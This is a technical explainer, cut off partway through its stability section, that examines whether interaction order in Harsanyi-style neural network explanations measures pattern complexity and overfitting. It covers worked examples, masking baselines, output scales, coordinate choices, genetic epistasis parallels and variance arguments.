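# Interaction order as a measure of complexity and overfitting in neural network explanations

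## What is an interaction, and what does its order count?

A deep neural network (DNN) is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters tuned on examples. A trained network can classify a photograph correctly, but its output does not show which parts of the photograph mattered or how they worked together. Explainable AI is the field that tries to recover this information. One approach is to write the network's output on a single input as a sum of effects, each attributed to a set of input parts that act together. Researchers call each effect an interaction and the number of parts in its set the interaction's order.

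Most of the work on this approach comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, counted more than 30 papers from the group in three years. The group often treats order as a measure of a pattern's complexity and high-order interactions as a sign of overfitting, in which a network fits peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in new data. How reliable either idea is depends on several choices in computing the interactions, because those choices change the results.

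### Masking and the output score

An input variable is a unit of the input that an experimenter can keep or hide, such as a patch of an image, a word in a sentence, a column of a table, or a cluster of points in a 3D scan. Masking a variable means replacing it with a fixed baseline value that should carry no information. The baseline varies by data type and by paper. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, describe the usual choice as the variable's mean over all samples. Ren and colleagues use a mask token for text and the centre of the cluster for 3D points. For images, they write zeros into an early layer of the network at the positions that correspond to the hidden patch. A network still responds to a mask token or a block of zeros, so changing the baseline changes the outputs on masked inputs and therefore the interactions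 computed from them.

The quantity to explain is the network's output score v, a single number. For classification, v is usually the log odds of the correct class, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.99 gives about 4.6. For language models, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) defines p as the probability of the token the model predicts next.

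N is the set of all n input variables, and v(x_T) is the score when the variables in the set T keep their values and the rest are masked. There are 2^n such masked inputs, from the fully masked one, x_∅, to the original. Ten variables require 1,024 masked inputs, and twenty would require more than a million. This is why the experiments use about ten variables even when the input has many more. For most of their image networks, Ren and colleagues divided an internal feature map into 8 × 8 patches and drew ten at random from the central 6 × 6 region. Computing all interactions on one input then took 35 to 40 seconds.

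### The formula and a worked example

The effect of a set S of input variables is

I(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_T),

where |S| is the number of variables in S. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity in 1963 for cooperative games, where it gives the part of a coalition's earnings that none of its smaller coalitions accounts for. Researchers therefore call it the Harsanyi dividend or Harsanyi interaction. The name AND interaction refers to the same quantity and describes its behaviour: the effect is present only when every variable in S is unmasked.

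For a single variable, the formula takes the score with only that variable visible and subtracts the score on the fully masked input. For a pair, it takes the score with both visible and subtracts the two scores with only one visible. That subtracts the fully masked score twice, so the formula adds it back once. For larger sets, the signs alternate in the same way. The result is the part of v(x_S) left after subtracting the fully masked score and the effects of all smaller sets inside S.

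Take three input variables with the scores in the second column below.

| Unmasked variables | Output score v | Calculation | Effect I |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | | |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 | 3 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 9 − 5 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 0 | 4 |

Variables 1 and 2 each contribute 1 alone and a further 3 together. Variable 3 contributes nothing alone or with only one of the others, but it raises the score by 4 when both are visible. Conventional attribution methods give each variable a single number, which obscures these interactions. The Shapley value, the best-known of these methods, divides every interaction equally among its members. Variable 3 therefore receives a third of 4, about 1.3, which doesn't show that its influence depends entirely on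 the other two.

### Why the effects always add up

The four non-zero effects sum to 9, the score on the full input. The scores on masked inputs can be computed the same way, by adding only the effects of sets with no masked variables. With variable 3 masked, only the sets inside {1, 2} remain, and their effects sum to 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, the score in the table. Researchers call this property universal matching. For every set S of unmasked variables, v(x_S) equals v(x_∅) plus the effects of all non-empty subsets of S.

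This holds because the scores for all smaller sets cancel. For example, in the total for the full input, the score with only variable 1 visible has a plus sign in I(1), a minus sign in I(12) and I(13), and a plus sign in I(123), so it drops out. When a set L has k fewer variables than S, the score v(x_L) enters the total once for every set lying between L and S, with alternating signs. The coefficients add up to (1 − 1)^k, which is zero for any k above zero, so only v(x_S) remains. Ren and colleagues also cite proofs that no other choice of signs or weights has this property. The reason is that, when the effects are calculated from the smallest sets upwards, each new masked input fixes exactly one new effect.

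This argument holds for any function of ten on-off switches, including the output of an untrained network with random parameters. Universal matching therefore guarantees that the interactions reproduce the network's score on every masked version of one input. By itself, it gives no reason to think that the network reaches its answer by checking these particular sets. Zhang and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that other representations are possible and that theirs is not fully equivalent to the function the network models. The case for treating interactions as the network's actual patterns depends on further findings, chiefly that a small number of interactions suffices.

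### OR interactions and the sparse split

Some patterns look needlessly complicated when written with AND interactions only. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts an AND pattern with an OR pattern. In "it was raining cats and dogs outside", the meaning "heavy rain" needs all four words of the idiom. In "the movie is disappointing and uninspiring", either adjective is enough to signal a negative review.

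Suppose that the score for negative sentiment is 0 with both adjectives masked and 3 with one or both visible. The AND formula yields 3 for each word and −3 for the pair, where the last effect only corrects a double count. An OR interaction, which is present when at least one variable in its set is unmasked, describes the same scores with a single effect of 3. Its formula is the AND formula with masking turned round, so that it starts from the full input and hides the members of S:

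I_or(S) = −Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_{N∖T}).

Here N∖T stands for all the variables outside T.

Real networks presumably contain both kinds of pattern, so the method splits each score into two parts, v_and(x_T) = 0.5·v(x_T) + γ_T and v_or(x_T) = 0.5·v(x_T) − γ_T. It applies the AND formula to the first and the OR formula to the second. An optimiser sets the free parameters γ_T to minimise the sum of the absolute values of all effects, a standard way of pushing most effects to zero. In the film review, this sum is 6 with an equal split (γ_T = 0 throughout), 9 if everything goes to the AND part, and 3 if everything goes to the OR part, so the optimiser would arrive at the last.

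The minimum need not be unique. In the three-variable example, the AND effects 1, 1, 3 and 4 have a total of 9. No split can have a smaller total, because the score has to rise from 0 to 9. But an OR interaction of 1 on {1, 2}, an AND interaction of 4 on {1, 2} and an AND interaction of 4 on {1, 2, 3} reproduce the same eight scores, and their total is also 9. Single variables carry 2 of the 9 points in the first version and none in the second, so the balance of orders that a study reports can depend partly on which solution the optimiser reaches.

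The published procedures also relax exact matching slightly. Ren and colleagues let the optimiser adjust each score by up to 2% of the difference in score between the full and the fully masked input, to remove small noise. Zhang and colleagues use a similar tolerance in their 2026 version, where the sum of effects must stay within 2% of the average such difference.

### Which interactions count as salient

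Few effects in a real network are exactly zero, so researchers call an interaction salient when its absolute effect exceeds a threshold τ and treat the rest as noise. Zhou and colleagues set τ at 5% of the largest absolute effect on the given input, as do Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. In their work on training dynamics, Ren and colleagues use 3% of the average absolute difference between the full and the fully masked score. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use 2% of the average difference in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*. An input whose effects are all weak may therefore have many salient interactions under a threshold tied to its own largest effect, but none under a threshold tied to an average, which is the same for every input.

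Whichever rule applies, few interactions tend to be salient. Zhou and colleagues found that 80% to 95% of interactions had effects close to zero in small networks for tables and images. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended this finding to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a network for 3D point clouds, and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. With ten variables there are about 2,000 possible AND and OR effects, and the average number of salient ones per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models. Keeping only the 100 largest effects still reproduced the scores on all masked inputs almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of about 0.997. This is evidence of compactness, although some of the sparsity arises because the optimiser searches for a compact description. Ren, Gao and colleagues also offer a proof of sparsity, under conditions that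 include having no interactions above a chosen order.

### What order counts

The order of an interaction is |S|, the number of input variables in its set. The "raining cats and dogs" interaction has order four if each word is a variable. In the three-variable example, with AND interactions only, the effects of order one add up to 2, and orders two and three hold one effect each, of 3 and 4. Studies usually report the strength at each order, which is the sum of the absolute effects of all salient interactions of that order, often with positive and negative effects shown separately. (An older measure, the multi-order interaction, uses the word "order" differently, for the number of other variables left unmasked around a pair.)

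Some orders have far more possible sets than others. Ten variables form 10 sets of order one, 45 of order two, 120 of order three, 210 of order four and 252 of order five. The counts then fall to 210, 120, 45, 10 and finally 1 at order ten. If every set had a random effect of the same typical size, the summed strength would peak at order five simply because that order has the most sets, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove for a network with random parameters. The reported strength at order five also depends on the salience threshold τ, because 252 effects just above τ can dominate the whole distribution but would add nothing if they were just below it.

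Order also counts only the variables that the experimenter has chosen to mask. In the 2026 image experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided the feature map into 25 blocks, took the ten most active as input variables and left the other 15 visible throughout. Patterns that involve permanently visible parts are still included in the sum, but at a lower order. If variable 3 in the worked example always stays visible, the effect of {1, 2} becomes 9 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 7, which is the old pair effect (3) plus the triple effect (4), so the triple effect is now counted at order two. An interaction of order three in the image experiments therefore involves three of the ten chosen blocks, with the other 15 always visible.

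### Overfitting and the two claims

Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct answers. A network overfits when it lowers its loss on the training examples in ways that fail on examples it has not seen. The usual sign of overfitting in these studies is the loss gap, the loss on test data minus the loss on training data, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe as the most widely used measure of overfitting. The gap can grow while the network is still improving. Ren and colleagues point out that networks acquire useful and overfitted features at the same time, so the test loss can keep falling while the training loss falls faster.

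The loss gap describes a whole network on a whole dataset. Interactions could allow a finer analysis, because we can check separately whether each one recurs. Zhou and colleagues call an interaction generalizable if it appears often in both the training samples and the test samples. If order predicted which interactions recur, a person could inspect a single prediction and judge how far to trust it without any test data.

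The first of the two claims is that order measures complexity. Zhou and colleagues define the complexity of an interaction as the number of variables in its set, and the group's later papers repeat the definition. A definition cannot be false, but this one may not match what people ordinarily mean by a complex pattern. Zhou and colleagues themselves say that a network's complexity differs from the complexity a person would perceive.

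The second claim, that high order signals overfitting, has weaker and stronger versions. In the weakest, Zhou and colleagues report that high-order interactions are less similar between training and test data than low-order ones. Ren and colleagues hold that overfitting starts when a network begins to acquire high-order interactions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a confident individual prediction may be unreliable if it draws on many high-order interactions. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, make the strongest claim, that learning non-generalizable interactions, which they describe as often complex, directly causes the loss gap. Evidence that high-order interactions differ more between training and test data would not show that overfitting starts when a network acquires them, and neither finding would show what causes the loss gap.

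What counts as a "high" order depends on the number of variables. Ren, Gao and colleagues give the example of an interaction among 100 variables, which would disappear if any one of them were masked and which people would usually regard as overfitted. That example is easy to accept, but the experiments mostly use ten variables, where a "high" order may be seven or eight. Cheng and colleagues, from the same group, have since revised the claim. They accept that low-order interactions generalize better, but they place most non-generalizable interactions at the middle orders, with far fewer at either extreme.

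## Does the number of variables measure how complex a pattern is?

Counting variables is a natural way to measure the complexity of an AND interaction, because each variable adds a condition that halves the number of masked inputs on which the effect is present. With ten input variables, an interaction of order one is present on 512 of the 1,024 masked inputs, one of order seven is present on eight, and one of order ten is present only on the original input.

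Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, and Zhou and colleagues use the same example to distinguish complexity for a network from complexity for a person. A person recognises a large ball as easily as a small one. Both groups argue that the large ball is harder for a network because it covers more pixels, and the network must establish that all of them are the same colour.

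There is some experimental support for this. Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs*, trained image networks on two tasks. In one, the network had to tell pictures with an entire bird head from pictures with only part of one. In the other, it had to tell pictures with a bird head from pictures without, so a beak or an eye was enough. Networks trained to recognise the entire head encoded more high-order interactions. (The measure was the older multi-order interaction.)

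Zhou and colleagues also trained a small network to reproduce a single AND pattern, using all 1,024 on-off combinations of ten inputs. The network learned low-order patterns directly, but it first approximated high-order ones with a mixture of lower-order effects, which it later removed. Part of this difficulty may come from how rarely high-order patterns occur. A pattern of order eight is present in only four of the 1,024 examples, so a network that always outputs zero has an average squared error of 0.004, compared with 0.5 for a pattern of order one.

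### Pixels, patches and tokens

Suppose a network responds only when four particular pixels are all visible. If each pixel is an input variable, the response is one interaction of order four. If the experimenter merges the four pixels into one patch, the order is one. Splitting a word into tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads, can raise the order. A word has order one as a single variable, but order three if the experimenter masks its three tokens separately and the model needs all of them.

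When variables are merged into units, the effect of a set of units is the sum of the original effects that involve at least one variable from each of those units and none from outside them. Merging can therefore lower an interaction's order but never raise it. In the three-variable example of the previous section, the strengths at orders one, two and three were 2, 3 and 4. Merging variables 1 and 2 changes them to 5, 4 and 0, although the network is the same.

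Experimenters often choose units for practical reasons. Liu and colleagues divided images into 8 × 8 patches because treating each pixel as a variable would have taken too much computation, while Cheng, Chu and colleagues used a 32 × 32 grid. For their language models, Zhang and colleagues selected phrases of one or more tokens by hand. For one analysis of image networks, they also merged neighbouring blocks to reduce 25 variables to 13. An order-three interaction among hand-picked phrases and one among image blocks have no common unit of complexity. Even the two balls both have order one if the patches are large enough for each ball to fit inside a single patch.

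### Rules with alternatives

The ball example also depends on the words "without exception". A more tolerant detector might score 1 when at least nine of the ten patches are visible and 0 otherwise. In terms of AND interactions, this rule has ten effects of +1 at order nine and one effect of −9 at order ten, for a total strength of 19. The strict detector, which needs all ten patches, has a single effect of +1. The tolerant rule therefore has nineteen times the high-order strength, even though it accepts 11 of the 1,024 masked inputs and the strict rule accepts only one.

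The table below shows the same problem with three variables. The middle column gives the AND effect of each single variable, each pair and the triple. The last column gives the coefficients under a different coding, explained below in the discussion of coordinates.

| Score | AND effects (single, pair, triple) | Coefficients in ±1 coding (single, pair, triple) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if all three are visible | 0, 0, +1 | +1/8, +1/8, +1/8 |
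| 1 if at least two are visible | 0, +1, −2 | +1/4, 0, −1/4 |
| 1 if at least one is visible | +1, −1, +1 | +1/8, −1/8, +1/8 |
| 1 if an odd number are visible | +1, −2, +4 | 0, 0, +1/2 |
| the number visible | +1, 0, 0 | +1/2, 0, 0 |

Expressing "at least one of three variables" with AND effects takes seven of them: +1 for each variable, −1 for each pair and +1 for the triple. The same pattern is a single OR effect of order three. With ten variables, the AND version needs 1,023 effects, mostly of middle order, while the OR version still needs one.

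OR interactions weaken the original argument for order. The order of an OR interaction is also the number of variables in its set, but each additional variable makes the condition easier to meet, not harder as in an AND interaction. An OR of three variables is present on seven of eight masked inputs, and an OR of ten is present on 1,023 of 1,024.

### The output scale

The rule "at least one of three" gives the same scores as a count of visible variables capped at 1. A network could produce these scores by adding up three independent pieces of evidence and then saturating, so that further evidence no longer raises the output. The formula returns effects up to order three whether the network uses the rule or the capped sum, because the result is computed only from the eight scores, which are the same in both cases.

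More gradual saturation can also produce interactions. Suppose that the log odds of a class are −3 when all three variables are masked and rise by 2 for each visible variable, up to 3. On the log-odds scale, there are only three effects, all of order one, so the variables do not interact. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. If the experimenter explains the probability instead, each single variable has an effect of 0.22, each pair 0.24 and the triple −0.48. The summed strengths at orders one, two and three are then 0.66, 0.72 and 0.48.

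Most of the studies use log odds, which avoids this particular distortion but doesn't settle which scale is right. Zhang and colleagues allow either the log odds or the logit, which is the network's score for a class before it converts the scores to probabilities. With more than two classes, the log odds equal the logit minus a nonlinear function of all the other classes' logits. A network whose logits are purely additive can therefore have high-order interactions in its log odds.

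Geneticists have studied this problem for longer. Their equivalent of a masked input is an organism or molecule with some mutations present and others absent, and they call an interaction between mutations epistasis. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, simulated a trait with five mutations whose effects added up, then passed the total P through a gently saturating curve, 3P/(1 + 2P). When they analyzed the result assuming additivity, they found interactions up to the fourth order, none of which they had put in.

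They also proposed correcting the scale before computing interactions, by plotting each observed value against the value predicted from the average effects of single mutations, fitting a smooth curve, and using that curve to make the scale linear. In a simulation with both curvature and real interactions, the recovered coefficients matched the true ones far better with the correction (R² of 0.93) than without it (0.24).

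A curved scale can create high-order interactions, which involve three or more mutations, but it did not explain all of them in the experimental data that Sailer and Harms reanalysed. They examined seven datasets with five or six mutations each and found a curved scale in five. In one of these, correcting for the curve almost eliminated two large pairwise interactions and changed the sign of six of 27 coefficients. High-order interactions remained in all seven datasets after the correction, accounting for between 2.2% and 31.0% of the variation, with an average of 12.7%.

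The scale matters more as order rises. In another of the seven datasets, second-order coefficients with and without the correction agreed closely (R² of 0.95), while third-order coefficients agreed much less (0.43). Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, compared two formulas for measuring interactions between mutations whose effects multiply. One uses a multiplicative scale throughout, and the other measures departures from multiplication by subtraction. On random data, the two formulas always gave pairwise interactions the same sign, but they disagreed on the sign of about 28% of three-way interactions, 43% of four-way and 48% of five-way. The five-way figure is close to the 50% expected by chance. Neural network studies that report positive and negative high-order interactions separately may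 have a similar problem, although they use neither formula.

Separating scale from interaction always takes some judgement. Sailer and Harms point out that a flexible enough curve would account for all the variation as an effect of scale, leaving no interactions. They recommend the simplest curve that fits, which is sensible, but the measured strength of high-order interactions then depends partly on the analyst's judgement.

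### The baseline value

*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examines how the choice of baseline changes the interactions. Its example is the function w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) at the input x_p = 3, x_q = 4. The natural baselines are 2 for x_p and 3 for x_q, because either one sets the product to zero. With these, the function has one interaction, of order two and size w. With a baseline of 1 for both variables, the effects become −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the pair, and the fully masked input scores 2w. The single second-order pattern now appears to have more total strength at order one than at order two.

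They prove a general version of this result for products of the same kind. If m of the baselines are wrong, one pattern can split into as many as 2^m patterns, and the extra ones have lower orders than the original. Intuitively, an imperfect mask leaves part of a variable's information in place. If masking a bird's forehead only blurs it, part of the response to forehead, eyes and beak remains, and the formula assigns that part to the eyes and beak. Masks can also add patterns. For example, the network may respond to several blacked-out patches in a row as it would to a black line.

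To see how much this matters, Ren, Zhou and colleagues masked random parts of images and measured the total interaction strength that remained or appeared. They subtracted the level found in white noise and divided by the strength in the original image, so lower values are better. Zero baselines scored 1.17 on handwritten digits and 0.66 on small colour photographs. Mean baselines scored 0.30 on digits, the best of the four existing methods, and 0.80 on photographs, the worst. The test used only 20 images from each dataset, but the results give little reason to expect one standard baseline to suit every network.

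The proposed solution is to learn the baselines by minimising the strength of low-order interactions, since wrong baselines create extra ones. On 100 artificial functions with known answers, this recovered about 98% of the correct values. However, nobody knows the correct baseline for a patch of a photograph, and penalising low-order interactions will tend to shift the measured balance towards high orders. Later work from the same group associates high orders with overfitting, so the two lines of work can lead to conflicting descriptions of the same network.

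*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes three ways to mask a variable: replacing it with a fixed baseline value, averaging over values drawn from the data, and averaging over only those values that are plausible given the visible variables. It treats the resulting decompositions as different objects, each specified by how the masked values are filled in.

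### Coordinates

The interaction orders that appear in a function depend on how it is written. Three-variable parity, for example, outputs 1 when an odd number of variables are visible. Its AND effects are +1 for singles, −2 for pairs and +4 for the triple, so the strengths at orders one, two and three are 3, 6 and 4. In the Fourier or Walsh basis, each variable is coded as +1 when visible and −1 when masked, and the score is a weighted sum of products of these numbers. Apart from a constant, parity has only one term in this basis, the product of all three variables.

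The advantage reverses for a plain AND of three variables, which is one effect in the AND form but has seven coefficients of 1/8 and a constant in the ±1 form, spread over every order. The AND formula measures each effect from the fully masked input, the OR formula from the original input, and the ±1 coefficients from the average over all masked inputs. The fully masked input is a natural zero because a masked variable is meant to be absent, but this favors the AND form only as a matter of convenience.

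Masking by averaging has a similar effect on parity. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) analyses a three-feature function whose average output is 1/2 whenever any feature is unknown, as is true of parity on random bits. With this masking, all pairwise effects are exactly zero and the whole signal is at order three. The Shapley interaction index, a common measure for pairs, still assigns ±1/4 to each pair because it distributes higher-order effects among the pairs they contain. A user who looked only at pairs would see either no interaction or a moderate one, depending on the index.

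Biologists have argued over a real case of this. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, showed that competing definitions of epistasis are versions of one mathematical transform with different weights. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, nonetheless argued that proteins are simpler than earlier studies had found, because those studies measured effects relative to a single reference sequence or did not properly account for a curved output scale. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, replied that the new method was exactly equivalent to the least-squares method behind many of the original analyses. On their account, both sides had fitted identical functions and disagreed only about how to interpret the coefficients. (How noise spreads through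 different bases is a separate question, which belongs with the evidence on stability.)

In some models of protein and DNA sequences, the analyst can choose how much of the variation each order explains. *GaugeFixer* describes a family of equivalent representations of these models, in which a parameter λ controls this split. In the limit of large λ, lower orders explain as much of the variation as they can, and higher orders explain only what is left.

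Switching between the AND and ±1 forms preserves the highest order with a non-zero effect. In the table, the four rules with a triple term in one form also have it in the other, and the simple count has it in neither. This maximum order is mathematically sounder than the distribution of strength, but it is of little practical use because a triple effect of 0.001 would count as much as one of 4. The studies instead use thresholds and summed strengths, which change with the form.

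### Order and description length

Another common measure of complexity is description length, the amount of information needed to write a pattern down. It can rank patterns in the opposite way from interaction order. For example, an AND of ten variables has order ten, the highest possible, but one set of variables and one number describe it completely. A sum of all 45 pairwise interactions among the same variables, each with its own strength, has order two but takes 45 numbers to describe.

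Even for single interactions, the two measures differ. Once the order is known, identifying one of the 45 pairs takes about 5.5 bits, identifying one of the 252 sets of order five takes about 8, and identifying the only set of order ten takes none. By this count, interactions of middle order are the most complex.

Jaeger, Fitzgerald and Harms (2026), in *Epistasis*, make a related argument about biochemistry. They regard interaction terms as the residuals of an additive model, the part it fails to fit, and compare a full set of them to a polynomial that passes through every data point. In their example, each mutation changes a protein's sensitivity and its maximum output, with no interactions between mutations. The measured response still has a three-way interaction because the output depends non-linearly on the two properties. Their model has 2(N + 1) parameters for N mutations, while the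 full interaction model has 2^N. Both have eight parameters for three mutations, but for ten mutations they have 22 and 1,024, respectively.

Description length depends on choices too. If all 45 pairwise effects equaled 1, their sum with k variables visible would have the short formula k(k − 1)/2. Still, the group's method already uses a similar idea. Zhou and colleagues cite Occam's razor to justify trusting an account with few interactions. Their method therefore judges the simplicity of the whole explanation by how few interactions it has, but the simplicity of each interaction by how few variables it involves. A ten-variable AND is as simple as possible by the first standard because it is a single interaction, but as complex as possible by the second because it involves all ten variables.

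Order has a precise meaning once an experimenter has fixed the units, the baseline, the output score and the permitted forms of interaction. For an AND, it is the number of chosen units that must all be visible before the score departs from what the smaller sets predict. If those choices are held constant, it is reasonable to compare the orders of two networks, or of one network at two stages of training. The output scale is the hardest to hold constant because it can change as a network trains. Zhang and colleagues divide by the overall interaction strength to correct for the growth of output values during training. This does not correct for a scale that has become more curved, which could raise high-order strength without any new pattern in the network. Fitting a curve at each stage of training, as Sailer and Harms did for mutations, would help to separate changes in the scale from new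 patterns.

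## Are high-order interactions less stable under small changes to the input?

Quanshi Zhang's group attributes the poor generalization of high-order interactions mainly to their instability. If a slight change in the input can alter an interaction's effect, or even reverse its sign, the interaction may push the network's outputs for two nearly identical inputs in different directions, and it is unlikely to help on new inputs. Zhou and colleagues support this explanation with a theorem and two experiments. The theorem is sound for a simple case, but the experiments are harder to interpret because the formula for an interaction combines twice as many output scores with each additional variable and can amplify small changes in those scores.

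### The variance theorem

The proof uses a Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a sum of terms, each a number multiplied by powers of the variables' distances from a chosen point. Zhou and colleagues expand the output score around the fully masked input, where each variable x_i has its baseline value b_i. With two variables, the terms include (x_1 − b_1), (x_1 − b_1)² and (x_1 − b_1)(x_2 − b_2). Masking variable 2 sets x_2 equal to b_2, so every term containing (x_2 − b_2) becomes zero. The AND effect of a set S is therefore the sum of the terms that contain every variable in S and no other variables.

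The next step adds independent Gaussian noise ε_i, with standard deviation δ, to each variable. To make the variables comparable, the proof places each baseline at the same distance α from the variable's original value, in the direction of its mean. Dividing by α turns each term into a coefficient multiplied by a normalized product. In the simplest term, where each variable appears once, this product is

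∏ over i ∈ S of (1 + ε_i/α),

apart from the sign of the noise, which makes no difference because the noise is symmetric. Without noise, the product equals 1.

The last step calculates the second moment, which is the average of the squared product. Each factor has an average of 1 and an average square of 1 + s², where s = δ/α is the size of the noise relative to the distance from the baseline. Because the noise is independent across variables, the averages multiply. A product of k factors has an average of 1 and an average square of (1 + s²)^k, so its variance is

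(1 + s²)^k − 1.

For s = 0.3, the variance is 0.09 at order one, 0.54 at order five and 1.37 at order ten. The standard deviations are 0.30, 0.73 and 1.17, so a typical fluctuation at order ten is larger than the effect. Terms with higher powers are more sensitive. If every variable appears squared, the same noise gives a variance of 0.38 at order one and about 82 at order ten.

Zhou and colleagues describe this growth as roughly exponential, but in the simplest case that is true only when the noise is large. When s is small, (1 + s²)^k − 1 is close to ks², which is proportional to the order k. The variance at order ten is about 10 times the variance at order one when s = 0.05, and about 15 times when s = 0.3.

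*Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula for the simplest term. It also proves a lower bound on how much a term's variance increases when more variables are added to it. Each new variable multiplies the bound by the squared average of its factor, which is 1 if the variable appears once. For the simplest terms, the bound therefore guarantees that variance rises with order, but not that it rises exponentially.

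### What the theorem leaves open

The formula gives the variance of a normalized product, but the actual effect also has a coefficient, and its variance scales with the square of that coefficient. If the coefficients halve with each added variable and s = 0.3, the variance falls from 0.09 at order one to about 0.000005 at order ten. The fluctuation at order ten is still larger relative to the effect, so the theorem is better evidence about relative stability than about absolute variance.

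Most effects also combine many terms. Zhou and colleagues argue that the terms for one set are roughly positively correlated, so their fluctuations reinforce each other. But two positively correlated terms partly offset each other if their coefficients have opposite signs. In their Bayesian paper, Ren and colleagues call the coefficients "usually chaotic" and so conclude that the whole effect should become less stable much as its terms do. That is a plausible guess about a typical network, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

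Assuming that all variables are equally far from the baseline is another simplification. Experimenters often use each variable's mean as its baseline, and a variable near its mean has a large s. An order-two interaction between one variable with s = 1 and another with s = 0.3 has a normalized variance of 1.18, compared with 0.99 for an order-eight interaction among variables with s = 0.3. The normalized variance can therefore depend more on which variables an interaction contains than on how many.

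The proof also does not fully apply to many real networks. A ReLU, a common component of neural networks, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A network made only of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, so its second and higher derivatives are zero at almost every baseline. The Taylor expansion of its raw output at such a baseline contains no interactions, although the network may have many once masking moves it from one linear piece to another. The AND formula can still measure these interactions because it uses only output scores, but the variance theorem does not describe them.

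Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real data vary in ways other than Gaussian noise, such as changes in texture or object shape. These changes affect many variables together. If the same noise reaches all k variables, their factors rise and fall together, and the variance at low noise grows with k² instead of k. Such changes could make high-order interactions less stable than the theorem suggests, while changes that move variables in opposite directions could make them more stable.

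### Two experiments

To test the theorem, Zhou and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the inputs of trained networks and measured the variance of each interaction's effect. They tested seven-layer fully connected networks on census and TV news tables, and the image classifiers AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11. Average variance rose roughly exponentially with order. In their Bayesian paper, Ren and colleagues found the same pattern with noise of standard deviation 0.05, using fully connected networks for the two tables and for handwritten digits, and a small image network for colour photographs.

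Both experiments averaged the variance over every possible set of a given order, and the large majority of these sets have almost no effect. According to the theorem, a set whose coefficients are all zero has no variance. If the sets with almost no effect nonetheless contribute much of the measured variance at high orders, the rising curve reflects something other than the instability of the patterns the network uses.

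Ren and colleagues also divided each interaction's mean effect by its variance, and this ratio fell as order increased. The ratio depends on the scale of the output, because doubling every output doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Dividing by the standard deviation instead would have made strong and weak interactions comparable.

The second experiment by Zhou and colleagues is more relevant in practice because it covers only salient interactions, defined as those with effects above 5% of the largest effect on each input. They applied an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input calculated to make the network give a wrong answer, and counted an interaction as inconsistent if its effect changed sign. The share of inconsistent interactions rose with order in AlexNet and VGG-11, which were trained on small colour photographs, and in the two networks for tabular data.

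High-order interactions may change sign more often only because their effects are weaker. If a perturbation shifts every effect by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10% of the largest effect, an effect at the 5% threshold will change sign about 31% of the time, while one at half the maximum will almost never change sign. If more of the high-order effects are just above the threshold, they will change sign more often even though the perturbation shifts all orders equally. The paper's main text does not compare high-order and low-order effects of similar size, which would be necessary to rule this out.

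The variance theorem does little to explain the sign changes. In its simplest case, the product changes sign only if the noise pushes at least one variable past its baseline. With s = 0.3, each variable has about a 0.04% chance of this, so an interaction of order ten changes sign about 0.4% of the time. Frequent sign changes must have another source, such as terms with opposite signs that nearly cancel, or changes in the output scores that the formula amplifies.

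### How the formula amplifies errors

An AND effect of order k is a sum of 2^k output scores, half with a plus sign and half with a minus sign. If each score has an independent error with variance q, the effect has an error variance of 2^k·q, which doubles each time the order rises by one. Ren and colleagues prove this in their work on training dynamics and use it to explain why networks learn low-order interactions first. The result is also a reason for caution about the measurements, since it applies to any set of scores, whether or not the network has a high-order pattern.

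Suppose each score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The resulting error in an effect has a standard deviation of 0.014 at order one, 0.057 at order five and 0.32 at order ten. If unmasking the whole input raises the score by 5 on average, a salience threshold of 3% of that increase is 0.15. A typical error exceeds this threshold from order eight upwards, so a network with no high-order patterns would appear to have unstable ones.

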